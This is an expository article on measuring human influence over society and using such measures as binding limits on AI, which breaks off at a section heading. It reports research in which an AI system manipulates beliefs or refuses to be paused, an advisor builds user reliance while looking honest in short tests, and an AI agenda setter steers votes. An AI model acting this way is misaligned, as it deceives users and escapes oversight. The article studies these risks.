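# Measures of human influence over society as enforceable limits on AI

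## Why limit the combined effect of AI on human influence

Most rules for artificial intelligence apply to one system at a time. For example, a developer tests a model before release, or a regulator checks whether a product is safe enough to sell. A system-level constraint instead limits the combined effect of many AI systems and the people and firms that use them. One proposed constraint would protect human influence over society, meaning people's ability to shape what the economy, the state and other large institutions do. It would set a floor, or minimum allowed value, for an aggregate indicator, which is a single number that describes a whole society, sector or company. Possible indicators include the share of consequential decisions that humans make or review, the share of income that goes to people for their work, and the degree of human control over key institutions and capital.

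Two lines of work lead to the idea. Computer scientists have tried for about a decade to keep a single AI system from disturbing its surroundings, but their methods are hard to apply to many systems at once. In January 2025, a group of researchers argued that people could lose their influence over society through a long series of ordinary, useful automations, even if no AI system misbehaves.

### Impact measures, for one system and for many

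An impact measure is a score of how much an AI system changes its surroundings compared with a baseline. Designers use it to penalize side effects. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, pointed out that a very powerful system with the goal of filtering spam could meet that goal by shutting down the internet. Nobody can list every such disaster in advance, so they proposed to penalize change as such. The system would maximize

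U = u − μR

where u is its score on the task, R measures how far the world differs from one in which nobody ever switched the system on, and μ sets how heavily that difference counts. To estimate R, the system might compare its forecasts for millions or billions of unrelated quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. A system that seized power would disturb some of them. One that only sorted mail would leave nearly all of them alone.

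A penalty on side effects can create different bad incentives depending on the baseline from which it measures change. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) tested several baselines in small simulated worlds. If the baseline is the world as it stood at the start, the system has a reason to block changes that other people cause. In one test, it took a dish off a sushi conveyor belt before a hungry customer could eat it. If the baseline is the world as it would have been without the system, that incentive disappears, but the system can gain a reason to undo its own work. In another test, it earned a reward for rescuing a vase from the belt, then put the vase back because the vase would have broken without the system. A floor on human influence also needs a baseline. A floor fixed at last year's level resembles the starting-state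 baseline, since it treats every later decline as a breach, whatever the cause.

For a single system, the approach has known faults but a clear purpose, which developers already pursue through written rules. Under the rules OpenAI describes in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, agents should fill in the missing details of a task while keeping real-world side effects under control.

Many systems can each pass such a test and still shift influence together. Suppose that 10,000 firms each hand to AI one in every 10,000 of the consequential decisions that a society makes. A regulator who flags any system that takes over more than one decision in 1,000 will flag none of them. Yet if no two firms hand over the same decision, humans end up making none. If each firm picked its decisions at random, some would overlap and the loss would be about 63 percent. The test misses the combined loss because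 it compares the world with one firm's system to the world without it, and the other 9,999 systems are present in both. A stricter threshold helps only if the regulator knows how many firms will use AI this way. To keep the total loss under a tenth, each of the 10,000 would have to stay below one decision in 100,000, and ten times as many firms could meet that threshold and still take over almost every decision.

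Armstrong and Levinstein warned that a series of low-impact AI systems might jointly have a large impact. They suggested making each system indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others, but called this a patch rather than a principled solution. They also described how designers could use such a joint impact deliberately. In their example, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and two systems each compute one coordinate for aiming a laser, assuming that the other is switched off. One coordinate alone is useless, so each system counts as low-impact, yet together they deflect the asteroid. A joint impact is welcome when the designers want it, but nobody has chosen the joint impact of the 10,000 firms.

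Robotics research offers a partial remedy. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) considers warehouse robots that do no harm alone but block a narrow corridor when several carry large shelves through it at once. The paper notes that earlier research on side effects mostly dealt with single agents. Its method adds a central monitor that scores the joint outcome and divides the penalty among the robots according to how much each could have reduced it by acting differently. Each robot then replans, taking its share into account. The method requires a measure of how bad the joint outcome is. A warehouse designer can supply one, but for a whole society it would have to come from an aggregate indicator.

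The effects of the 10,000 firms only add up, but AI systems also influence each other. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), populations of AI agents that behaved well when tested alone settled into bad positions through social influence. In some cases, a population of 50 or more could be tipped by hostile agents making up less than 10 percent of it. Großmann (2026) concludes more generally in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that a system whose parts are all aligned, meaning that they act as humans intend, is not necessarily aligned as a whole. This supports looking at the combined effect of AI systems, but does not yet explain why to look at their effect on human influence in particular.

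### The gradual disempowerment argument

Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that these institutions serve people tolerably well partly because people act deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because the institutions need people in order to run. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always been true. A consumer can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas find it worth their while to supply it, and has money to spend mainly because the consumer's own work is worth something to somebody else. Governments need taxpayers, and even a dictatorship needs soldiers and police, who can refuse an order.

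If AI does the work, this dependence weakens, and so do most of the deliberate levers. A strike has little force against an employer who can do without the strikers. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to rentier states, which live on oil revenue and similar income and can therefore be less responsive to their citizens. Firms and governments would move in this direction even if nobody planned it, because those that kept humans closely involved would fall behind those that did not. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes the process as an accumulation of local delegations, many of them rational, and adds that humanity as a whole has no central authority and no designed control loop.

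Two parts of the argument matter for measurement. First, output might grow quickly and people might become richer in absolute terms while their share of economic power shrank, so the usual statistics would not show the decline. Second, fixing a problem in one domain can do damage in another. If a state taxes AI profits and pays the money out to citizens, it protects their income, but it no longer depends on their taxes, and they now depend on its payments. An indicator of household income would not show this loss of influence.

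The evidence for all this is historical analogy and reasoning about incentives, perhaps unavoidably, since it has not happened yet. Gradual disempowerment is also still loosely defined. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework that would define it clearly, even for military systems alone, and warns that the decreases in human control may be too subtle to notice before people have given up their authority. The scenario has already received public attention, and CBS News covered it in October in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026).

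### From metrics to limits

Kulveit and colleagues propose a range of metrics for detecting the loss.

| Domain | Metrics that Kulveit and colleagues propose |
|---|---|
| Economy | Labor share of GDP; AI share of GDP, as a category separate from labor and capital; fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make; scale of AI spending without supervision; distribution of wealth between AI-heavy and human-centered industries |
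| Culture | Proportion of widely consumed content that humans, as opposed to AI, primarily create; prevalence and depth of relationships between humans and AI; changes in how culture passes from person to person; ability of leading AI systems to sway emotions, write persuasively and create ideologies |
| Politics | Complexity of legislation, as a stand-in for whether humans can understand it; role of AI in legal processes, policy formation and security forces; effectiveness of traditional democratic mechanisms |

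They would also track the links between domains, for example how far AI takes part in lobbying, where economic power turns into political power.

They offer these metrics for measuring and monitoring. They separately suggest ways to restrict AI, including mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, limits on AI ownership of assets and taxes on AI revenue, but they do not propose a rule that a metric must stay above a given level. Using the metrics as binding limits is therefore a large further step. It requires choosing a number for each limit, and they leave open where the thresholds lie beyond which human influence is critically compromised. Monitoring can go on for a while without that answer. But monitoring alone invites the question that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, asked about the proposals: "if you find an issue then what do you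 do about it?"

A number can be used in three ways, and each gives people different reasons to tamper with it. The first is as an indicator, which is a number that somebody watches. For example, the website *Tracking AI Influence* collects metrics of AI's role in important social functions. Companies gain or lose little from what it displays, so few have a motive to distort it.

A target is a number that somebody tries to raise, with no point at which to stop. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) explores an AI system whose goal is to increase a combined measure of human power, where power means the ability to attain a wide variety of goals. In its analysis, some of the system's incentives are attractive and others are doubtful. The system might strategically manipulate people's beliefs, sometimes refuse to let people pause or destroy it, and redistribute power among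 them. It would do each of these only when doing so raised the measure, so the paper leaves open whether they are faults, and the measure itself cannot settle that question.

Under a constraint, a firm maximizes its profit subject to H ≥ F, where H is the indicator of human influence and F is the floor. When H is well above F, the constraint doesn't affect what firms do. When H is near F, firms want the cheapest way to keep it up, which may or may not involve any human influence. A constraint is also stricter than the penalty in an impact measure, which a large enough reward can outweigh. Krakovna and colleagues preferred penalties because a strict ban on irreversible change would stop a household robot from breaking eggs to make an omelette. A floor for society has some of the same rigidity. It will sometimes forbid automation that would have done good, so its defenders have to show that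 the protection is worth the lost benefits.

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once people or machines try to move the measure. The match depended on how everyone behaved before, and the pressure changes that behavior. Großmann cites an experiment by Gao and colleagues (2023) in which stronger optimization of a stand-in measure first improved the true result and then made it worse. A mild push on an indicator may therefore look successful but be poor evidence of what a hard push would do.

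An indicator can also mislead when nobody is gaming it. Gaming means deliberately raising an indicator without raising the human influence it stands for. For example, an insurer whose AI system settles claims might route each settlement past an employee who has four seconds to press a button. The share of decisions with human review would rise, but no claimant would get a different answer. A misleading reading is a change in an indicator that nobody engineered and that does not reflect a change in human influence. When the price of oil jumps, oil producers' profits rise, and labor's share of national income can fall even though no AI system has replaced anyone. In a recession, profits may shrink faster than wages, which raises labor's share without any gain in human influence. A fine makes sense for the insurer, but nobody should be fined because the price of oil rose. A regulator who cannot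 tell the two cases apart will penalize companies that did nothing wrong and overlook some that gamed the indicator.

### Whether any such limit is needed

Some critics doubt that the decline will happen at all. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios assume unhindered technical progress, when society shapes and obstructs technology as it develops. The objection is fair against forecasts but weaker against a floor. If society does slow the adoption of AI, the indicator stays high and the floor restricts no one, though measuring the indicator still takes resources.

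The economist Tyler Cowen, in a response that Mowshowitz reproduces, asked when humans were ever in control, and expected checks and balances to persist because AI systems were unlikely to collude against people. Mowshowitz answered that the argument doesn't depend on collusion or on anyone having been in control. In his account, human preferences shaped events because institutions that strayed too far from them lost the cooperation they needed. If that is right, a floor on human influence would protect the conditions under which institutions have to take people into account, rather than some earlier state of human control.

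Comments on the paper raised a more direct challenge. Suppose researchers learn to make each AI system do what its user wants, at little extra cost. A shareholder, board member or minister could then ask such a system whether a proposed arrangement would leave them powerless, get an honest answer, and choose a different arrangement. Self-interest would be enough to keep at least some humans in charge, without public spirit or coordination. The critic who pressed this point accepted handing decisions to AI and cared instead about who ultimately got to spend the profits. The critic also thought most people might still lose their jobs and their influence to a small group of other humans.

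Defenders of the paper replied that competition still rewards delegation, however obedient the AI systems are. A company whose managers take hours or weeks to reach an informed decision competes with one whose AI systems can simulate the whole meeting in seconds. Leaders who insist on the slow method tend to lose their positions to leaders who do not. Mowshowitz argues that the same would hold if everyone had an obedient AI system, because people would get more of what they want by letting the system pursue it freely. Some defenders added that AI systems mostly serve companies and governments, whose interests can differ from those of everyone inside them, including the chief executive.

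According to the critic, the two sides disagree about whether keeping humans in charge slows a group down once or permanently. If the group is delayed once and then grows as fast as its rivals, it stays somewhat smaller but is still able to compete. If it grows more slowly every year, the gap keeps widening. A group that grows one percentage point a year more slowly than its rivals falls to about half their size in 70 years, and at ten points a year this takes about seven. Neither side has data to settle which case applies, and the answer may well differ between, say, a hospital and a trading firm.

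The two cases call for different limits. If the cost recurs, voluntary restraint is a losing strategy, and there is a clear rationale for constraining all competitors, since a burden they all share gives none of them an advantage. Such a constraint works only on the competitors it covers, which is one reason Kulveit and colleagues regard limits on AI influence as mostly stopgaps. If the cost comes only once, requiring humans to make a minimum share of decisions would protect something that was in little danger. The measures to watch would then be how much capital humans control and how many people hold it, since human control would still count as complete if three people owned everything.

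## Stating which human influence the limit protects

Measuring human influence, or setting a minimum for it, requires stating whose influence is meant, over which matters, and in what sense. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. One group can therefore have control where another has lost it, and people can lose control over small matters while keeping it over large ones. People can also lose control without any AI system gaining it. For example, they lose control over their food supply if the software that routes food deliveries fails and nobody can do the routing by hand. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, similarly distinguishes AI systems that actively exercise power over people from those that undermine people's power to get what they want. A measure of how much AI systems dominate people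 would miss the second kind of harm.

### Participation, power, recovery and welfare

An indicator might track any of four things. Participation means that humans take part in a decision, for instance by voting or signing. Power to change outcomes means that a different choice by those humans would lead to a different result. The ability to take power back means that people could end an arrangement in which AI decides and then manage without it. Welfare is how well people live. Any two of these can diverge, and each pair does in at least one of these cases. But the four often rise and fall together, so an official with a small budget will be tempted to measure only the cheapest.

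| Case | Take part? | Can change outcomes? | Can take power back? | Live well? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A constitutional monarch signs every law and may refuse none | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| A city leases its water system to an AI operator for a year at a time, with no say until renewal, and keeps a crew who could run it by hand | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Doctors can overrule an AI system on any patient, but the hospital could no longer run without it | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
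| A village governs itself by open meeting and is very poor | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, asked in a podcast interview how kings who began with absolute power ended up as figureheads with little freedom to act. Many kept their title and a comfortable life, so a count of royal signatures and an index of royal living standards could both have stayed high while the kings lost power.

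Some definitions join two of the four. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) defines collective self-governance as both the capacity to decide together how to govern a community and the ongoing act of doing so. That is reasonable as an ideal, but a regulator enforcing a binding rule who accepted the act as proof of the capacity would encourage firms to maintain the act while letting the capacity go.

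Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, put more weight on recovery. They count humanity as permanently disempowered once it has lost both its influence over the long-term course of civilization and any realistic way to restore it, even if people survive and prosper. Delegation alone is not permanent disempowerment as long as humans keep effective decision rights, can replace the system, and have institutions that can revise the arrangement. By this standard, the city with the leased water system has given up little, though the hospital may have given up more than its doctors notice.

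Recovery is hard to observe because nobody exercises it in normal times. In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux of the American policy institute RAND gives three reasons it might fail. AI systems in control would have to hand power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from many institutions at once would be costly and complex. Recovery therefore depends on participation, because people lose skills they don't use. The city's standby crew will still be able to run the pumps only if it runs them now and then, even in months when the AI operator would do the job better.

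Kulveit and colleagues worried that institutions would stop needing people and so stop answering to them. A limit that addresses this worry should protect people's power to change outcomes and their ability to take power back. Participation is then useful as evidence of that power and as practice in using it, while welfare needs its own policies. Someone who cares only about welfare could object that protecting anything else is wasteful wherever AI does the job better. This objection is strong for a single hospital or water company, whose customers can still complain to a government that needs their votes. It is much weaker for a whole society, because people without any power live well only as long as whoever holds it wants them to.

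### Counting the coalitions that can decide

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, make the power to decide countable. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) also apply this theory to society's control of AI, in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*. Moon and Boudreaux's basic unit is the decisive coalition, a group whose agreement is enough to settle a choice. A decisive coalition is minimal if it needs every member.

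On a board of five that decides by majority, any three members who agree can settle a vote, and if one of them changes sides, the other two fall short. The minimal coalitions are therefore the ten possible groups of three. Moon and Boudreaux propose to track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. If all five board members are human, all ten minimal coalitions are fully human.

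They describe three routes by which AI erodes this position. In human disenfranchisement, fewer humans hold deciding roles. If the board abolishes two seats because software now does their work, any two of the remaining three members can decide. The minimal coalitions shrink from three members to two but are still all human.

In AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain a say of their own, either formally or because the human in the seat always does what the system recommends. If AI members take two of the five seats, there are still ten minimal coalitions of three, but only one is all human. Six combine two humans with one AI member, and three combine one human with both AI members. Every coalition still contains a human, so the board would meet a requirement of at least one. Moon and Boudreaux suggest minimum requirements for human presence in high-stakes domains, but the protection these provide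 depends heavily on the number of humans required, as this example shows.

The third route is AI agenda control, in which AI systems shape the options that reach human decision-makers. It can leave all these counts unchanged.

The counts also leave out how members tend to vote. Two copies of one model that receive the same papers may well vote alike every time. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) predicts that a few companies and a few models will dominate at first, so that a handful of actors would in effect make decisions that millions of people used to make. The Banzhaf index can show how voting alike affects the board. A member is critical in a winning coalition if it would lose without them, and a member's index is their share of the critical positions across all winning coalitions. When five members vote independently, each is critical in the six coalitions that contain exactly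 two of the others. Each therefore has 6 of the 30 critical positions, or 20 percent. Two AI members together have 40 percent, which matches their share of the seats.

If the two AI members instead always vote together, they act as one voter with two votes, alongside three humans with one vote each. Three votes win. The pair is critical when one or two humans side with it, which gives six coalitions. Each human is critical in only two coalitions: one with just the AI pair, and one with just the other two humans. The pair therefore holds six of the 12 critical positions, or 50 percent of the power with 40 percent of the seats. Each human's share of the power falls from 20 percent to just under 17, although the seats and voting rules are unchanged.

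This result also assumes that each human votes as if by tossing a coin, because the index gives equal weight to every combination of yes and no votes. If the three humans always agreed, they would win every vote and the AI pair would have no power. Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, cautioned that the power members have under the rules helps predict their behavior but is not enough to predict it alone. A regulator would need the board's voting record to find out whether the 50 percent is realistic.

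The share of minimal coalitions that are all human also depends on the size of the institution. Suppose that AI members hold 10 of the 101 seats in a parliament that decides by majority. If everyone votes independently, they hold about 10 percent of the Banzhaf index, but only about one minimal coalition in 1,900 is all human. A floor on this share would treat human influence as nearly lost in the parliament but much better preserved on the board of five, where AI members hold two of the five seats. Comparing institutions of different sizes by this share is therefore misleading.

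Moon and Boudreaux also identify a terminal state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. They treat this state as the point of irreversibility and propose tracking the trend against it. If the coalition consists of AI systems, humans no longer decide anything. But a lone human ruler who settles every question also fits the description. The ruler is then the one minimal coalition, which is 100 percent human, the highest value a floor on composition could require. Read literally, the description even fits a board that acts only by unanimous consent, since only the full board can settle a choice, although every member of the board has a veto and nobody but the ruler has one under the ruler.

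| Arrangement | Minimal coalitions | Members in each | All-human coalitions | AI share of Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five humans, majority | 10 | 3 | 10 | 0% |
| Three humans, majority | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0% |
| Three humans and two AI members, all independent | 10 | 3 | 1 | 40% |
| Three humans and two AI members that always vote together | 10 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| Five humans, AI chooses the options | 10 | 3 | 10 | 0% |
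| Five humans, unanimity | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0% |
| One human ruler | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0% |

Whether the lone ruler should count as a breach depends on whose influence the floor protects. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* treats power concentrating in small groups and power leaving humans entirely as two forms of collective disempowerment, and gives reasons to expect the concentration of power in AI systems to be worse. Voters can remove a president who takes more risks than they like, and other elected bodies can intervene, while AI systems may face little democratic oversight and act in ways that nobody can explain. That comparison relies on the president being elected, so it doesn't cover a ruler whom nobody can remove. The essay *Human empowerment in an AI society* also counts people imposing their will on others as disempowerment. A floor meant to protect most people, rather than humanity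 as a whole, needs a minimum size for decisive coalitions as well as a minimum human share.

The model fits boards, courts and parliaments best because they have members and voting rules. Moon and Boudreaux think the metrics apply to many kinds of decision processes, but it is much harder to say which coalition determines the price of bread or what millions of people read. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making, but until such audits produce results, the case for these metrics rests on the mathematics.

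### Choosing the options

An AI system that prepares the list of options for the board of five humans can narrow the board's choice without changing either measure. If six sites are available for a new clinic and the system shows the members only two, they still debate and vote as before, but the other four sites are never considered. All ten minimal coalitions are still human, and humans still hold the whole Banzhaf index. The figures for the board with two AI members would also stay the same, at one all-human coalition in ten and 50 percent of the power. Boudreaux considers agenda control the subtlest of the three routes, and practically invisible, because people do not know about options that they never see.

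An agenda setter can keep proposals from a vote, and can sometimes also get the same outcome a dictator would. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) studies an agenda setter who has no vote and faces an odd number of voters. In each of a fixed number of rounds, the setter may propose a replacement for the current policy, and a majority vote decides between the two. The policy that stands after the last round takes effect. Everyone knows everyone else's preferences, and nobody can commit in advance to a later choice. Suppose that for every policy except the setter's favorite, there is another policy that both the setter and a majority prefer to it. Then, given enough rounds, the setter gets the favorite.

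For example, the board owns a plot with a library on it, and could replace the library with a park or a parking lot. Two members prefer the parking lot, then the park, then the library. Two prefer the park, then the library, then the parking lot. The fifth prefers the library, then the parking lot, then the park. A majority of three therefore prefers the library to the parking lot. But the AI system that sets the agenda ranks the parking lot first and the library last, and it has two rounds of voting.

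The system first proposes the park, which four members prefer to the library. It then proposes the parking lot, which three members prefer to the park. The board has now replaced the library with the parking lot, which most members like less. Members who look ahead do no better. If they reject the park in the first round, the system can offer it again in the last round, and it will pass. If they accept it, they will end up with the parking lot. Three members prefer the parking lot to the park, so those three vote to accept the park.

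The trick works only if preferences run in a circle, as these do. If a majority prefers the library to every alternative, it can vote down each proposal. But the library must already be in place, because otherwise the setter can avoid ever proposing it.

Counting the agenda setter as a member of the coalition is a partial fix. If a clinic site needs both a place on the AI system's list and three human votes, each of the ten minimal coalitions contains the AI system, so the number of all-human coalitions falls from ten to zero. The system's share of the Banzhaf index rises from zero to about 35 percent. But whoever does the counting has to know that the agenda setter exists and whether it has any discretion. A program that lists every site in alphabetical order has none, so counting it as a member would understate human power.

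A better safeguard is to give every member the right to add an option, which removes the veto. To use the right, members need the time and knowledge to think of an option themselves. An indicator could track how often members add options and how often those options win. A count of additions alone would be easy to game, since a firm could have its staff submit proposals that nobody would choose.

### Power that people can foresee and use

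Tracking how widely people use AI would be much easier than mapping coalitions and agendas. However, the forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects that many proposed metrics of this kind do not distinguish empowering from disempowering uses. If everyone uses AI to write all of their code, they do not necessarily lose any power that matters, and many would welcome the extra work it gets done. The adoption figure could be the same whether programmers can now build whatever they imagine or no longer understand what they release. The post suggests supplementing adoption figures with other evidence, such as interviews with people who use AI in a given job.

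Researchers have also defined power formally, without reference to adoption or votes. POWER, a measure from Turner and colleagues, is roughly how well someone in a given position could do at best, averaged over many possible goals. Money raises it by helping with most goals. Empowerment, a measure from Klyubin and colleagues, is how much information a person's actions can carry into their later surroundings, or loosely, how many distinguishable futures the person could bring about.

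The post raises a difficulty for formal measures of this sort. A person given a remote control to the universe, but no explanation of the buttons, is not particularly empowered. Suppose the remote has 1,024 buttons and each reliably produces a different future. The holder's empowerment is ten bits (the base-2 logarithm of 1,024) with or without labels, because the formula depends on which future each button produces and not on what the holder knows. Without labels, a holder who wants one particular future has a 1 in 1,024 chance of pressing the right button. The post also warns that such measures may be poor goals for an AI system. A system rewarded for the number of buttons it provides would have little reason to explain them.

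According to the post, people may therefore be more disempowered when they are less able to predict important features of how a system behaves. An artist has power over a picture if they can realize a particular vision, while someone who prompts an image generator and keeps the best result is closer to a curator. According to a comment on the post, a piano is empowering in a way that raw waveforms are not, even though a person can produce any sound wave with a programming language and only some with a piano. The piano's designers built it for human hands and ears, and a player can learn what each key does.

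People need both actions that make a difference and a fair idea of what the difference will be. Prediction alone is not enough, since a prisoner may know the next day's schedule to the minute without being able to change it. One possible test is to ask the managers of an AI-run warehouse what would happen if they changed one of its instructions, then make the change and compare the result with their prediction. If they are often wrong, they have less influence over the warehouse than their formal authority suggests.

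The post mentions two further signs of disempowerment, people's own reports and their rubber-stamping of AI decisions. Auditors can detect rubber-stamping by sending reviewers cases that they ought to flag. Self-reports are easy to collect, but they may miss a loss of agency, which Boudreaux expects to feel like convenience or relief.

### Losing influence through advice

The harder case is an AI system that only gives advice. The person takes every action and can always ignore the advice, so participation stays at 100 percent. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how that person can still lose power.

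Oberman avoids the averaging in POWER because the result depends on which goals go into the average and how much each counts. In the model, for any goal, a person's power is the best result they can guarantee even if the advisor picks its messages to do the most harm. Oberman deliberately applies this worst case to helpful advisors too, following the idea in republican political philosophy that people are unfree while they depend on someone else's arbitrary will, even if it is never used against them. The definition thus separates power from welfare, since a person with a kind and competent advisor may live very well and still be able to guarantee little.

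The model tracks reliance, written ε, which is the fraction of a person's behavior that follows the advice. In each round, the person does as the message directs with probability ε, and otherwise does what they would have done without it. Reliance then changes according to

ε(next round) = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

where η is how strongly the latest message builds reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. Oberman gives the example of driving directions. They are usually right, so the driver stops checking them, and a year later cannot reconstruct the route alone. The driver's goals never changed. As ε rises, what the person can guarantee falls or at best stays level, whatever the goal, provided that the advisor could also recommend anything the person might do unaided.

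The advisor in the model earns approval and does not seek power. People who rely on it approve more readily, and in each round it can give either the most helpful answer or a slightly less helpful one that builds reliance. In Oberman's smallest example, the reliance-building answer lowers approval by 0.1 points in that round and, the first time it is given, raises approval by 0.01 points in every later round. Reliance does not fade, and the advisor values each round 5 percent less than the one before. With that discount, the later gain from the first such answer is about 0.097 points in a 15-round session, slightly less than the initial loss, and about 0.102 points in a 16-round session. The advisor's best strategy is therefore never to build reliance in 15-round sessions, and to start doing so in 16-round ones.

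If the relationship has no end, the same figures make it worthwhile for the system to build reliance for 64 rounds. The person then follows the advice about 47 percent of the time. In this example, the person values a hard task, and the harmful advice points to an easy, worthless one. They can therefore guarantee only about 53 percent of what they could have secured alone. An evaluator who tested the system in short sessions would have seen only honest, helpful advice.

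This makes a single check at launch a weak safeguard. Oberman proves that if the limit on how far any one message can move the person is scaled to their current reliance, it is satisfied automatically at every step while reliance climbs. A fixed cap on reliance works better because it limits how much of the guarantee the person can lose. Wiping the advisor's memory often enough removes the incentive to build reliance. Both measures also give up some useful help, and neither restores what the person lost by following past advice, such as a house they sold.

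Oberman's index of disempowerment adds the value lost through past steering to the guarantee lost through reliance, then subtracts a credit if the advisor helps. The credit makes sense for judging how someone has fared, but it is risky when the index is used as a floor. The credit for a very helpful advisor could cancel out the lost guarantee, so the index would show little disempowerment while the person depended entirely on the help continuing. A regulator who wanted to protect power would have to track the lost guarantee separately.

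The model is deliberately simple, and its numbers illustrate a mechanism rather than describe real users. It leaves out people who use advice to form a better plan of their own, such as a driver who infers from a suggested turn that there is traffic ahead and picks a third route. This may make advice look more dangerous than it is. The model also leaves out changes in what people want and skills that fade from disuse, which may make advice look safer than it is. Neither a cap nor a memory wipe would prevent those effects. Finally, the model covers only one person and one advisor. A cap protects that person only because the conversation cannot loosen it, but the officials who would set a cap for a whole society also take advice from AI systems. Oberman leaves open whether any cap could be protected from the influence it is meant to limit.

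## Counting the decisions that humans make or review

A rule that protects people's power over outcomes needs evidence of who decides, and the most direct evidence is a count. The decision share is the fraction of consequential decisions that humans make or review:

D = Σ wᵢhᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The sums run over all consequential decisions in a given period. For decision i, hᵢ is 1 if a human made or reviewed it and 0 if nobody did, and wᵢ is its weight. If every weight is 1, D is a plain count. A regulator has to choose what counts as one decision, which decisions are consequential, how much weight each one gets, and when a human counts as having made or reviewed one. These choices can move D from near zero to near 100 percent for the same company in the same month.

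Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI systems may make more and more of the economy's decisions, a shift that the usual economic statistics would miss. The share of decisions that humans make or review could measure this shift fairly directly, if the decisions can be counted.

### What counts as one decision

Suppose a supermarket chain's software resets the prices of 20,000 products in each of 500 stores every night. That is ten million decisions if each price tag counts, 20,000 if each product counts, and one if the whole nightly update counts as a single decision. The software may even make no decisions, since a manager chose the pricing rule last spring and the software has only applied it since. The human share of decisions is therefore near zero under the finest count and 100 percent under the coarsest. Neither count is absurd, because shoppers pay individual prices, but the manager could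 change all of them by changing the rule.

Kulveit and colleagues write that people have handed only a small amount of decision-making to algorithms, in areas such as product recommendation, trading and logistics, and that human decisions still guide most economic activity. This is plausible if activity is measured by money spent or hours worked, but it is probably false, and may have been for years, if activity is measured by the number of decisions. An online shop's software, for example, ranks its products afresh for every visitor.

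AI companies' own reports count the work of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps, in more than one unit. *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现*, an article by 杨 on a Chinese financial news site, reports that the AI company Anthropic analyzed more than a billion decisions that its agents made in August 2026. A monitoring program blocked about one decision in 47,000. Anthropic also counts transcripts, which are records of an agent's work and can contain many decisions. A different monitor flags one or two transcripts in every thousand. A human share could therefore be calculated with either decisions or transcripts as the denominator.

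The safest unit to count is an event that someone outside the company can recognize, such as an answer to an applicant, a settled insurance claim or a signed contract. Standing rules need a separate count. For the supermarket, a regulator could record who adopted the pricing rule and how many prices it set without anyone looking at them.

### Which decisions are consequential

Lawmakers have already had to define which automated decisions matter. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, uses a general test. Colorado's AI Act lists areas of life, and New York City's Local Law 144 covers only one.

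| Law | Decisions covered | Degree of automation that triggers the law | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Those with a legal or similarly significant effect on a person | The decision rests solely on automated processing | In force since 2018; EU institutions are negotiating changes to the GDPR |
| Colorado's AI Act, 2024 text | Those with a material effect on access to, or the terms of, education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services | AI output assists the decision and could alter its outcome | Legislators in 2025 postponed its start to June 30, 2026 |
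| New York City's Local Law 144 | Hiring and promotion | A score or recommendation substantially assists or replaces human discretion | The city has enforced it since July 2023 |

A list is easier to apply than a general test, but it leaves out whatever its drafters did not think of. All three laws also concern effects on individuals, because their purpose is to give individuals rights. If a bank's software recommends closing half of its branches and the board agrees, none of these laws applies, because no applicant has received a decision. Yet Kulveit and colleagues want to track the automation of major corporate decisions like this one.

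Another approach is to look at how bad a mistake would be. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) apply this approach to companies that build the most advanced AI. They single out go/no-go decisions, or choices to proceed or stop, in which a mistake would do serious harm or be difficult to undo. Examples are approving an expensive training run, releasing a model and weakening the oversight of AI agents. Pistillo and colleagues note that an existing list of AI research tasks, from the research group Epoch AI, includes choosing the next experiment but not relaxing the monitoring of agents. A company that counted only the tasks on that list could report a high human share even if software decided how closely it was monitored.

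Surveys of AI use do not measure the share of all consequential decisions that people delegate to AI. Benzinga's *Anthropic's Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) reports that more than half of roughly 250,000 conversations with Anthropic's AI model, Claude, involved people delegating consequential tasks. The sample contains only conversations with AI, so it excludes decisions people made without it, such as choosing a mortgage alone.

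### Weighting decisions by their stakes

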